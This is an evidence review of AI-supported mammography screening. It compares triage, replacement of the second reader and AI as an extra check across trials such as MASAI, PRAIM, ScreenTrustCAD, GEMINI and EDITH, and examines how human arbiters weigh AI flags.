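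Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workflow. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. Fourteen radiologists read the added mammograms, and none reported noticing them. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary work and 12% in the sitting. In the sitting, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work.

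Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found a similar shift. They used 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, sensitivity had been 61% and specificity 98%. When three radiologists reread the cases without AI, not knowing how many had cancer, sensitivity rose to 81% and specificity fell to 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists reading a pile of low-score mammograms to shift the other way, raising fewer false alarms but missing more cancers.

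These results look more like a change in the radiologists' threshold than in their skill. Evans and colleagues describe laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which the frequency of disease affected how confident readers were, but not how well they could tell abnormal cases from normal ones.

Neither experiment tested the conditions that triage creates. Both compared something close to ordinary screening with a set in which half the cases had cancer. In PRAIM's labelled group, the frequency of cancer falls from about 0.6% to 0.02%. Radiologists in a study also know that their decisions will not bring a healthy woman back for tests, which may make them more willing to flag a case.

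The frequency of cancer changes much less in the high-score pile. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the Boston experiment, points out in an editorial that Hall (2025) quotes in *Mammography Study* that removing half the cases only doubles the frequency of cancer in the rest, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Triage may therefore do little to make radiologists more attentive to the suspicious cases, while making cancer very rare in the others.

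A higher threshold for recalling women with low-score cases is partly reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In ordinary screening in PRAIM, where one woman in 160 had a detected cancer, the shadow would mean about an 11% chance of cancer. In the labelled cases, it would mean about 0.3%, if the shadow and the AI's label are independent evidence. PRAIM's radiologists recalled 68 women for each cancer they found in labelled cases, compared with about six in the other cases. But radiologists read the labelled cases to catch the AI's mistakes, and they will catch very few if they discount every doubt because the AI gave a low score.

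PRAIM gives some direct evidence on whether the label has this effect, because the AI also scored the control group's cases. The figures below are unadjusted.

| Cases the AI labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

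In these cases, radiologists in the AI group found cancers at little more than half the control group's rate, as we would expect if the label made them less careful. But they also recalled slightly more women, which does not fit that explanation. The difference in cancers could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software.

Reading times are just as hard to interpret. Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on a labelled case and 30 seconds on a case with no prediction. They may have searched less carefully because of the label, but clear mammograms are also quicker to read. PRAIM did not measure reading times in the control group.

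The possible harm looks small at PRAIM's threshold. If the AI group had found cancers in labelled cases at the control group's rate, it would have found about 16 more, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert. But this comparison leaves out cancers missed at screening, and careless reading would add to those.

MASAI counted the cancers that appeared later, known as interval cancers, and it offers the best reassurance. If single radiologists had missed many more cancers in low-score cases, the interval cancer rate should have risen, and it did not. However, fewer missed cancers among high-score cases could have hidden an increase among low-score ones. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm. This is a possible warning sign, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

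Danish figures are encouraging too. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% after Denmark's programme introduced AI. Because these figures compare results before and after the introduction, other changes over that time may have contributed to the improvement.

### Hiding the score or skipping the reading

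Hiding the score can keep the low-score reading independent. Norway is testing this in AIMS 1, a randomised trial that aims to recruit about 140,000 women. *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's registry entry for the trial, describes a design in which one radiologist reads cases that score 1–7 and two read those that score 8–10. The radiologists don't know the score or whether a colleague will read the same case. They see the AI's scores and marks only at the consensus meeting, which also considers every case scoring above 9.8, even if neither radiologist found anything suspicious. This seems a better safeguard than MASAI's arrangement, because radiologists can't read a case less carefully on account of a low score they haven't seen.

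A companion trial, AIMS 2, will show radiologists the AI results from the start, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. Comparing the two trials should help show what difference seeing the score makes. The comparison will be imperfect because the trials use different centres and AIMS 2 also gives intermediate-risk cases to a single radiologist.

The alternative is to leave the low-scoring examinations unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the labelled cases. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), an editorial, describes a similar calculation for 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. Triage could have cut human reading by about 70%, but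 would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

A Spanish trial tested this approach on 31,301 women, applying both the AI strategy and standard double reading to the same examinations. Under the AI strategy, no human read the low-risk cases, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer of the results, which were published in 2026, workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that the recall rate was non-inferior. Skipping the low-score cases therefore did not prevent extra recalls among the others. It also means that no radiologist sees a cancer to which the AI gives a low score.

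According to Allegretto, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by January 2026. No other randomised trial of triage between one and two readers appears to have reported since. England's EDITH trial, which includes a triage arm, only began in November. ScreenTrustMRI, which Hall (2026) describes in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported in December, but it used an AI score to decide which women with clear mammograms should have an MRI scan.

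Lång says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening. According to the article, other parts of Europe have too.

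## Putting the AI in the second reader's place or adding it after both readers

A programme can also keep AI from influencing anyone's first look at a mammogram by showing its result only after a radiologist has recorded a decision. The AI can replace the second reader, or two people can read as usual, with the AI's flags counting only afterwards. Researchers in Sweden, Scotland and Germany have tested these designs in working screening programmes. Every woman in those studies still had two human readers, so the results for replacement are calculations of what would have happened with only one.

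### Why the timing matters

The AI can analyse the images at any time, but the independence of a radiologist's reading depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. A radiologist who has not seen the AI's marks cannot be influenced by them to search marked areas harder or unmarked areas less carefully.

Separate opinions are also easier to study. If researchers know what each reader decided alone, they can work out which cases any combination of readers would have sent to arbitration. They cannot do this with MASAI's AI arm because the radiologists already knew the AI's score.

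The protection usually ends at arbitration, where people can see the AI's marks. Radiologists who attend those meetings also learn what the AI tends to flag, and Lehnen and colleagues warn that this could have influenced their German readers' later work. Even if the marks stay hidden, a radiologist who knows that an AI will check every case may search less carefully.

### ScreenTrustCAD: replacement worked out from three readings

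ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, was the first large prospective test of replacing the second reader with AI. Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The AI flagged every case that scored above a threshold the researchers had set in advance using other data. A flag from any of the three readers sent the case to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

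The researchers could then compare different combinations of readers on the same women. They estimated what one radiologist and the AI would have achieved by leaving out the cases that only the other radiologist had flagged. The table shows numbers of cancers, calculated from rates that Sossavi and colleagues list.

| Readers before the consensus discussion | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
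|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 4.84 | 3.1% |
| The AI alone | 246 | 4.43 | 1.55% |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled about 4% fewer women. The study met its aim of showing that this pair was no worse at finding cancer. The pair found 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist flagged, a net gain of 11. Recalls fell because flags from only the second radiologist had led to about 70 more recalls than flags from only the AI.

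Replacing the second reader with AI also changes which cases go to consensus discussion, because the AI's flags take the place of the second radiologist's. Recalls can fall even if more cases are discussed, because the radiologists may dismiss more of them.

The calculation leaves out the effects of actually replacing the second reader. The radiologists at the consensus discussion had three readings to consider, but would then have only two. The first radiologist also knew that a colleague would read the same case, and might read differently without that backup. The table counts only the cancers that screening found, so it cannot show how many each combination missed.

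ScreenTrustCAD's results are better than average for this design. Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies of AI as an independent second reader and found that detection was 2% lower and recalls were 12% higher than with ordinary double reading, though both differences could be due to chance. Most of those studies simulated the AI on old mammograms, which puts it at a disadvantage. If the AI flags a cancer that both original readers missed, the flag often looks like a false alarm, because the woman was not recalled for tests that could have confirmed the cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI's flags could lead to recalls and biopsies.

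### GEMINI: an extra check after the final decision

Researchers in Aberdeen kept the AI's opinion hidden for longer in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women screened in 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each mammogram, and a third settled disagreements. None of them could see the output of the AI, a commercial system called Mia. A case went to an extra review only if they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged.

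Two or three senior readers did this review together, with up to three suspicious regions outlined on each image. They were told to recall women with clearly suspicious findings or subtle changes that might be cancer.

The AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had not recalled, about one in eight of those in the study. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. That is 20% of those recalled, close to the centre's usual rate of 21.9%, but the AI flagged 122 women for each cancer found. Seven of the cancers were invasive, and the other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, three of them high-grade.

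Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, where the third reader had decided against recall. The AI's flag prompted another review. An extra check after arbitration can therefore correct arbiters' mistakes as well as readers' oversights.

A member of the research team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
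| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. Even if every review had taken the maximum time listed in its row of the table, the panel would have needed about 18 hours, compared with about 357 hours for two ordinary readings of all 10,889 mammograms.

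The reviewers also recorded why they did not recall the other 1,290 women:

- 53.6% had earlier mammograms that showed no notable change;
- 30.2% had a harmless-looking finding in the region the AI had outlined;
- 7.0% had calcium deposits in blood vessels;
- smaller groups had scars from earlier surgery, no visible lesion, or a finding that doctors had already investigated.

More than half of the rejected flags were thus dismissed because of information that the AI did not use. De Vries and colleagues suggest that an AI able to compare a mammogram with earlier ones would create less work for reviewers.

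They also take the quick rejections as a sign that senior readers were willing to overrule the AI. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the readers were correct each time. A reader who expects nine in ten flags to be false may dismiss a real cancer in 20 seconds. The women's three-year follow-up will show how many of the 1,290 went on to develop cancer.

### Which parts of GEMINI were live

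GEMINI's main result combines this live check with a simulation. Because the AI had scored every mammogram in the background, de Vries and colleagues could calculate the effect of 17 arrangements that they had specified before collecting data. In one group of arrangements, which they call "triage negatives", the AI replaces the second reader only when neither it nor the first reader flags a woman for recall. Otherwise, a second person reads the case.

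The table shows five of the 17 arrangements. The changes are relative to ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers. The last column assumes one person does each extra review.

| Arrangement | Live or simulated | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra check | Live | 117 | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI as an extra check, stricter threshold | Simulated | 116 | +9.3% | +4% |
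| AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both clear a case | Simulated | 106 | −12.2% | −37% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Simulated | 105 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Primary arrangement: the live extra check plus the −37% arrangement | Part live, part simulated | 117 | −0.8% | −31% |

The primary arrangement would find 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings and almost the same number of recalls. The extra cancers were all found in the live part, while the savings were entirely simulated. Recalls among the women in Aberdeen actually rose by 11.3%, and the primary arrangement avoids that rise only because the simulation removes recalls that the second reader had started.

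The 31% saving also depends on having one reviewer for each flagged case, but GEMINI used two or three. The saving would be 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. By the same arithmetic, the live check increased the number of human readings by about 12% to 18%, although most of the extra readings were very short.

In the simulation, skipping the second reader when the AI and the first reader both cleared a case would have lost none of the 106 cancers. This is encouraging, but with so few cancers, the true loss could still be as high as about 3%. The simulation also assumes that people would read the same way with fewer cases and no colleague checking their work.

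The AI could not read roughly a tenth of the mammograms sent to it, so the gains would be smaller across all women who attend screening. An IT fault kept the mammograms of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI, though their cancer detection and recall rates were similar to those of the others. The threshold was a compromise, because there was no time for the recalibration that Mia's maker had recommended before the study. The AI flagged 14.6% of cases, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same centre.

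The stricter threshold in the table would have reduced the flags for extra review from 1,345 to 896 and missed only one of the 11 cancers. As in the Hungarian programme, reviewing many of the flags near the threshold added work but found almost no cancers.

### A third reader at the consensus conference

In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI's flags went to the ordinary consensus conference instead of a separate review. Among 15,356 women, this increased the cases sent to the conference from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. The number of cancers found rose from 105 to 115.

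| Added by the AI, per 1,000 women | GEMINI | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for human review | 124 | 56 |
| Recalls | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Cancers found | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

The AI in Aberdeen flagged more than twice as many extra cases as the German one, but reviewers recalled only 4% of them, compared with 17% in Germany. Germany's stricter threshold probably explains part of this difference, because the cases flagged there should have been more suspicious on average. The review process may matter too, because the Aberdeen panel knew that routine reading had already ended without a recall, while the German conference considered the AI's cases alongside those that radiologists had referred. The studies also used different AI systems, and the Aberdeen women had more cancers to begin with, so the comparison cannot show which process works better.

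Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged in the German results were invasive, and all nine were slow-growing and hormone-sensitive. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative ones, which tend to be aggressive. The AI gave three of those four a low score, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

This is a small number of cancers, and MASAI found more of both kinds with fewer human readings. But it is a reason to look at the types of cancer as well as the total before removing a reader.

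The researchers also found a rule that might help the AI catch more cancers. None of the cases the AI flagged only for calcium deposits, with a region score below 75, turned out to be cancer. Leaving those cases out and flagging masses that scored just below the threshold would have raised the AI's sensitivity from 88.7% to 93.0% and the number of cases it flagged from 1,223 to 1,759. The researchers chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other women.

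### Readings saved and arbitration added

Lehnen and colleagues also used the average results of their ten radiologists to calculate what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two readers. The two designs can therefore be compared on the same women. The table counts each conference case as three readings, because two readers and a programme director attended.

| Arrangement | First and second readings by people | Conference cases | Total human readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
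|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 30,712 | 1,403 | 34,921 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist and the AI (simulated) | 15,356 | 1,848 | 20,900 | 704 | 110 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 30,712 | 2,264 | 37,504 | 838 | 115 |

Replacing the second reader with the AI would have increased the conference's work by almost a third but still reduced total human readings by 40%. Adding the AI as a third reader increased total human readings by 7%. The reduction from replacement is large because it removes one human reading for every woman screened, while the extra conference cases affect only about 3% of women.

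But a conference case takes longer than an ordinary reading. In Aberdeen, first and second readings usually take 30 to 60 seconds and arbitration takes one to two minutes. If each person at the German conference spent twice as long on a case as on an ordinary reading, the saving from replacement would fall from 40% to about 32%. Replacement also shifts work towards the most experienced people, who may already be the scarcest. Sossavi and colleagues similarly warn that replacing a reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration".

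That warning applies most to an AI that often disagrees with radiologists. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI would remove 1,000 readings for every 1,000 women but send 90 more cases to arbitration. Those cases would add only 270 readings even with three arbiters, but a centre whose arbitration panel meets once a week might still struggle to keep up. An NHS study of arbitration in 50,000 women also found a lower total workload despite more arbitration, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

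### Only replacement removes a human opinion

When an AI joins two human readers, every case that either person flags still goes to arbitration. The AI can add cases to arbitration but cannot remove any. If the human readers work as carefully as before, and arbiters treat their flags in the same way, the programme will find every cancer it would have found without the AI. The AI's extra flags will also lead to more reviews and more recalls.

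When the AI replaces the second radiologist, screening misses the cancers that only that radiologist would have flagged for recall. There were eight such cancers in ScreenTrustCAD and four or five in the German simulation. These cases never reach arbitration, because the two remaining readers agree.

Replacing the human second reader with AI can increase the total number of cancers found, as it did in both studies, while missing cancers in other women that the human would have found. The total doesn't show these losses. A programme can detect them only if people continue to second-read some of the cases that the AI and the first reader have cleared.

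If arbitration covers only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI can also mean that no second person checks for a false alarm when the first reader and the AI both recall a case. GEMINI's "triage negatives" arrangement avoids this by having a second person read every case that the first reader wants to recall. It still saves most of the second readings, because first readers clear the great majority of cases. It does not protect against cancers that both the first reader and the AI miss.

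### EDITH: testing replacement and triage in the NHS

A British trial called EDITH is testing what happens when the second reader is actually absent. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 UK screening centres. Women take part unless they opt out.

The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days, in equal numbers, to one of three arms:

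- **Standard reading.** Two people read each mammogram without AI.
- **Replacement.** One person reads the mammogram, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- **Triage.** The AI rates each case first, and the readers can see its rating. One person reads low-risk cases and two read high-risk ones.

Disagreements go to a third reader or a panel. In the triage arm, cases with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. According to the registry, at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer detection. Since only one person reads most cases in the AI arms, this presumably applies to recalls, so a radiologist and an AI would not be able to recall a woman without a second person.

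Each centre runs all three arms with one AI system, which the researchers assign at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would use five systems. Each system will be used in about six centres, so differences between the systems will be hard to separate from differences between the centres. The researchers therefore plan to compare the systems on stored mammograms towards the end of the trial, including how well each works with different makes of mammography machine.

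If the AI cannot read a woman's images, two human readers will read them, but she will still count in the arm her clinic day belonged to. Counting these women will make the AI's effect look smaller than in GEMINI, which left such women out, but will better show what a whole programme could expect.

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers consider detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI. An AI arm meets the recall criterion if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000 women.

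The recall limit is strict by the standards of earlier studies. GEMINI's live check added five recalls per 1,000 women, and the German third reader added almost ten. Replacing the second reader fits the limit better, with one extra recall per 1,000 in the German simulation and about one fewer in ScreenTrustCAD. MASAI's AI arm had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 than its control arm.

The detection target could be even harder to meet, depending on how the statisticians apply it. As worded in the registry, the test requires evidence that an AI arm finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard reading. With 220,000 women in each arm and about ten cancers per 1,000, the margin of error would be roughly 0.6 per 1,000, and somewhat more after allowing for the grouping by clinic day. If an AI truly found one extra cancer per 1,000, the trial would easily show that it was better than standard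 reading, but would rarely show that the gain was at least one per 1,000.

According to its ISRCTN entry, EDITH will also record the length of reading sessions, time on task, readers' experience and the number of cases they read, along with the AI system and its threshold. These measures could show whether radiologists speed up or tire differently when an AI is the other reader. They cannot directly show whether a radiologist in the triage arm would have made the same decision without the AI's rating. Other secondary outcomes include arbitration, workload, cost, AI failures, the size and type of cancers, and results by age, ethnicity, income group and breast density.

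The replacement arm should keep the first human opinion independent of the AI in each case, but the readers will already be familiar with the AI. According to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre starts with a short period in which two people read as usual and may also consider the AI's result, so that staff can check the system and get used to it. If the same people read for all three arms, what they learn from the AI in one arm could affect how they read in the others, as it could have in MASAI.

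The trial began recruiting in November 2026, more than a year later than first planned. Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that Cambridgeshire was the first area to start and that the trial has £10 million in public funding.

In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Its president, Katharine Halliday, had earlier responded to the trial's funding by saying that AI "carries major risks" and that expert clinical oversight would be essential.

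According to the registry entry, the main analysis will take place at the end of the trial, before the interval cancers are known. A final analysis will follow once every woman has had another round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, so the trial cannot fully show whether replacement leads to more missed cancers until late 2031 at the earliest.

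## What arbiters do when the AI and a radiologist disagree

When an AI replaces the second reader, a cancer that only the AI has flagged goes to arbitration, and the woman is recalled only if the arbiters agree. In the studies so far, arbiters have been good at dismissing the AI's false alarms but much worse at recognising the subtle cancers it flags.

### Rerunning arbitration in London

Warren and colleagues reran arbitration using the mammograms of 50,000 women screened at two London centres, mostly in 2016. In the human arm, the arbiters worked from the two original readers' recorded opinions. In the AI arm, Google's AI replaced the second reader. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two arbiters decided together whether to recall the woman.

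Eighteen radiologists and four radiographers made 8,732 of these decisions, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. They trained on the system with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases showing the AI's decision and the true outcome.

Each pair looked at the current mammogram, and the one before it if there was one, before seeing the earlier opinions, so they could form their own view. Their decisions did not affect any woman's care.

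The AI arm performed about as well as the human arm, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. This met the study's target of being no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. People did 46% fewer first and second readings, even after allowing for the women whose images the AI could not process. If one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, people spent 36% less time at one centre and 44% less at the other.

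The smaller saving was at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, where arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Its recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%, and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 17.0% to 20.7%. This is probably because the AI and the first reader agreed on fewer false alarms than the two human readers had, so more false alarms went to arbitration. Both figures barely changed at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

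### Why the sensitivity was only about 50%

The sensitivity is low because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram. The original screening had found 352 of these 723 cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screening round, three years later. Readers who repeated the original decisions exactly would therefore have had a sensitivity of 352 out of 723, or 48.7%.

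Counting this way was meant to show whether the AI could catch some of the other 371 cancers early. The results before arbitration suggested that it could, since at least one reader in the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The table gives the numbers of cancers implied by these and the other published percentages.

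| When the cancer was found | Total | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The AI arm was 70 cancers ahead before arbitration but only 9 ahead after it, and that lead of 9 could be due to chance. A calculation that leaves out arbitration doesn't include this drop. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI at five British services and estimated that using it as second reader would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%. In London, the rise after human arbitration was under 3%.

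The human arm also shows how much arbitration varies without AI. The new arbiters had the same images and the same two opinions as the original ones, yet they dismissed 26 cancers that the original process had found and recalled 21 women whose cancers it had missed. The AI arm lost 24 of the originally detected cancers, almost the same number. So the arbiters treated these more visible cancers much the same in both arms, and the AI lost its lead among the cancers that nobody had found at the time.

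### Subtle cancers looked like false alarms

The AI flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbiters correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them, or 74%. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer: 13 whose cancers the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancers appeared at the next round.

Breaking down the AI's flags by type of case shows which cases the arbiters could tell apart. The numbers of flags on cancers are estimates from the published percentages.

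| Women the AI flagged | Number | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters were excellent at telling visible cancers from false alarms, but did no better than chance with cancers that surfaced later. For each of these later cancers the AI flagged, it also flagged about 30 women without cancer, so an arbiter who saw nothing convincing had good reason to reject the flag.

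Telling arbiters to trust the AI more would not have solved this. If they had recalled all 2,400 women for whom they overruled it, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, with roughly 25 false alarms for each extra cancer detected.

### What the AI had marked on the 93 dismissed cancers

Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was on the mammograms of 84 of the 93 women. Warren and colleagues compared those positions with the AI's boxes.

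| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one wrong place | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only wrong places | 36 |

In the last group, the AI flagged women who had cancer but marked the wrong place. These flags count as correct in the study's headline figures, but an arbiter who sees normal tissue in the marked area has no reason to agree with them. Even if the arbiters had recalled these women, the follow-up tests might well have focused on the wrong spot.

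This is a general weakness of the system on early cancers. In London, it flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers but put a box on the cancer itself in only 16%. Kelly and colleagues found that when it flagged an interval cancer, it identified the correct breast 88% of the time and the precise position 58%. They argue that studies should report accuracy by breast and preferably by lesion, and the cases of these 36 women support that recommendation.

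If the arbiters had accepted only the 48 flags that marked at least one cancer correctly, the AI arm's sensitivity would have been about 56% instead of 49%. The difference is a reasonable upper estimate of the sensitivity lost through the dismissals.

The figure is an upper estimate because the experts marked the cancers with hindsight. For a cancer that turned up later, they drew the box where it would eventually appear, even if the earlier image showed little. Some of the AI's correct boxes may therefore have surrounded tissue that looked normal to any human. A study of old mammograms also can't show whether further tests in 2016 would have confirmed a cancer diagnosed in 2019.

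The cancers that arbiters dismissed had an average of 1.27 wrong AI boxes each, nearly three times as many as the cancers on which arbiters agreed with the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that these boxes distracted the arbiters. They also compare the figure with 0.12 wrong boxes per woman without cancer, but 93% of those women had no boxes at all. The women without cancer whom the AI did flag had an average of about 1.7, so arbiters saw about as many wrong boxes on a dismissed cancer as on an ordinary false alarm.

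The number of wrong boxes may partly reflect how subtle the cancers were. An AI could well mark several places when a cancer is hard to locate, and the arbiters would have found the same cancers hard to see even with a single box. Only an experiment that removed the extra boxes from some cases could show how much harm they do.

**Earlier mammograms.** Of the 93 women, 70 (75%) had a previous mammogram for the arbiters to look at, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. For 46 of the 70, the arbiters recorded that the earlier images had changed their decision. (This is given as 66% in the paper's results section but 71% in its discussion.) The arbiters knew they had evidence that Google's AI lacked, because it does not use earlier images.

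Earlier mammograms usually help arbiters decide. A shadow that has looked the same for three years is probably harmless, and the reviewers in Aberdeen's GEMINI study rejected more than half of the AI's extra flags for this reason. But a slow-growing cancer can also look nearly the same from one screen to the next, and arbiters seem to have missed some cancers that way.

Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. At women's first screens, when there are no earlier screening images to compare with, the AI flagged 7.1% of women and found 10.0 cancers per 1,000, while the human first reader flagged 11.8% and found 9.2 per 1,000. At later screens the AI still found more cancers, but also flagged more women than the human readers.

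### How much was distrust?

The London arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 dismissed cancers and in 48% of the AI arm's arbitrations overall. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Asked when it was unreliable, 12 said it flagged too many calcium deposits and 12 mentioned women with earlier mammograms.

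Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, give the developer's view. They describe the 93 cancers as a downside of arbitration and call for work on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. But the arbiters' complaints were specific and largely accurate. The AI put its box in the wrong place on more than two-fifths of the dismissed cancers, so improving its accuracy in locating cancers should come before building trust in it.

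The 24 women whose only box was correct are the better evidence that arbiters rely on the AI too little. But even in these cases, the arbiters saw only a box, with no score, no description of what was in it and no indication of how it differed from the rest of the breast.

### Stockholm: recalled less often, but more often with cancer

ScreenTrustCAD allows a more direct comparison of the weight arbiters give to an AI and to a colleague, because its arbiters made real decisions. A flag from either radiologist or from the AI sent a case to a consensus discussion. The two radiologists in that discussion could see the AI's score for the examination, an outline around each finding and a score for each outline, so they had more information than the arbiters in London.

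*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed what happened to 5,489 cases, grouped by who had flagged them.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
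| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Arbiters were a third as likely to recall a woman flagged only by the AI as a woman flagged only by a radiologist, but cancer was more than six times as likely among the women recalled in the AI-only group. Similarly, arbiters were less likely to recall a woman flagged by the AI and one radiologist than a woman flagged by two radiologists, but cancer was ten times as common among those recalled in the AI group.

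The extra cancers included invasive ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that 13% of women flagged by the AI alone had invasive cancer, compared with 3.07% of those flagged by one radiologist.

If the arbiters had applied the same standard to the AI's flags and the radiologists' flags, we might expect the women they recalled from each group to have similar chances of cancer. A much higher cancer rate among the recalled women flagged by the AI suggests that the arbiters required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags. Dembrower and colleagues call this "differential reliance" and think it may hide part of the AI's benefit.

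### Why the Stockholm figures do not prove distrust

The percentages in the last column are averages, which can differ even when arbiters apply the same standard to the AI's flags and the radiologists'. Suppose arbiters recall every woman whose chance of cancer they put at 2% or more. The radiologists' flags are mostly borderline, so the women recalled have an average chance of 3.4%. The AI's flags are more mixed. Twenty show a tumour that the two readers overlooked, with an 80% chance of cancer, another 66 are borderline, at about 4.5%, and the rest are obviously harmless. The arbiters would recall 86 women and find 19 cancers, matching the actual results, without any prejudice against the AI.

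Some evidence supports this explanation. Dembrower and colleagues reported in their first paper on the trial that the AI's outline was in the right place for all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged. An arbiter who looked there may simply have seen the tumour. But not all the flags were clear-cut. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* shows one of these cancers, a 6 mm tumour in a 49-year-old woman, which had an AI score of 54, just above the threshold of 53.4.

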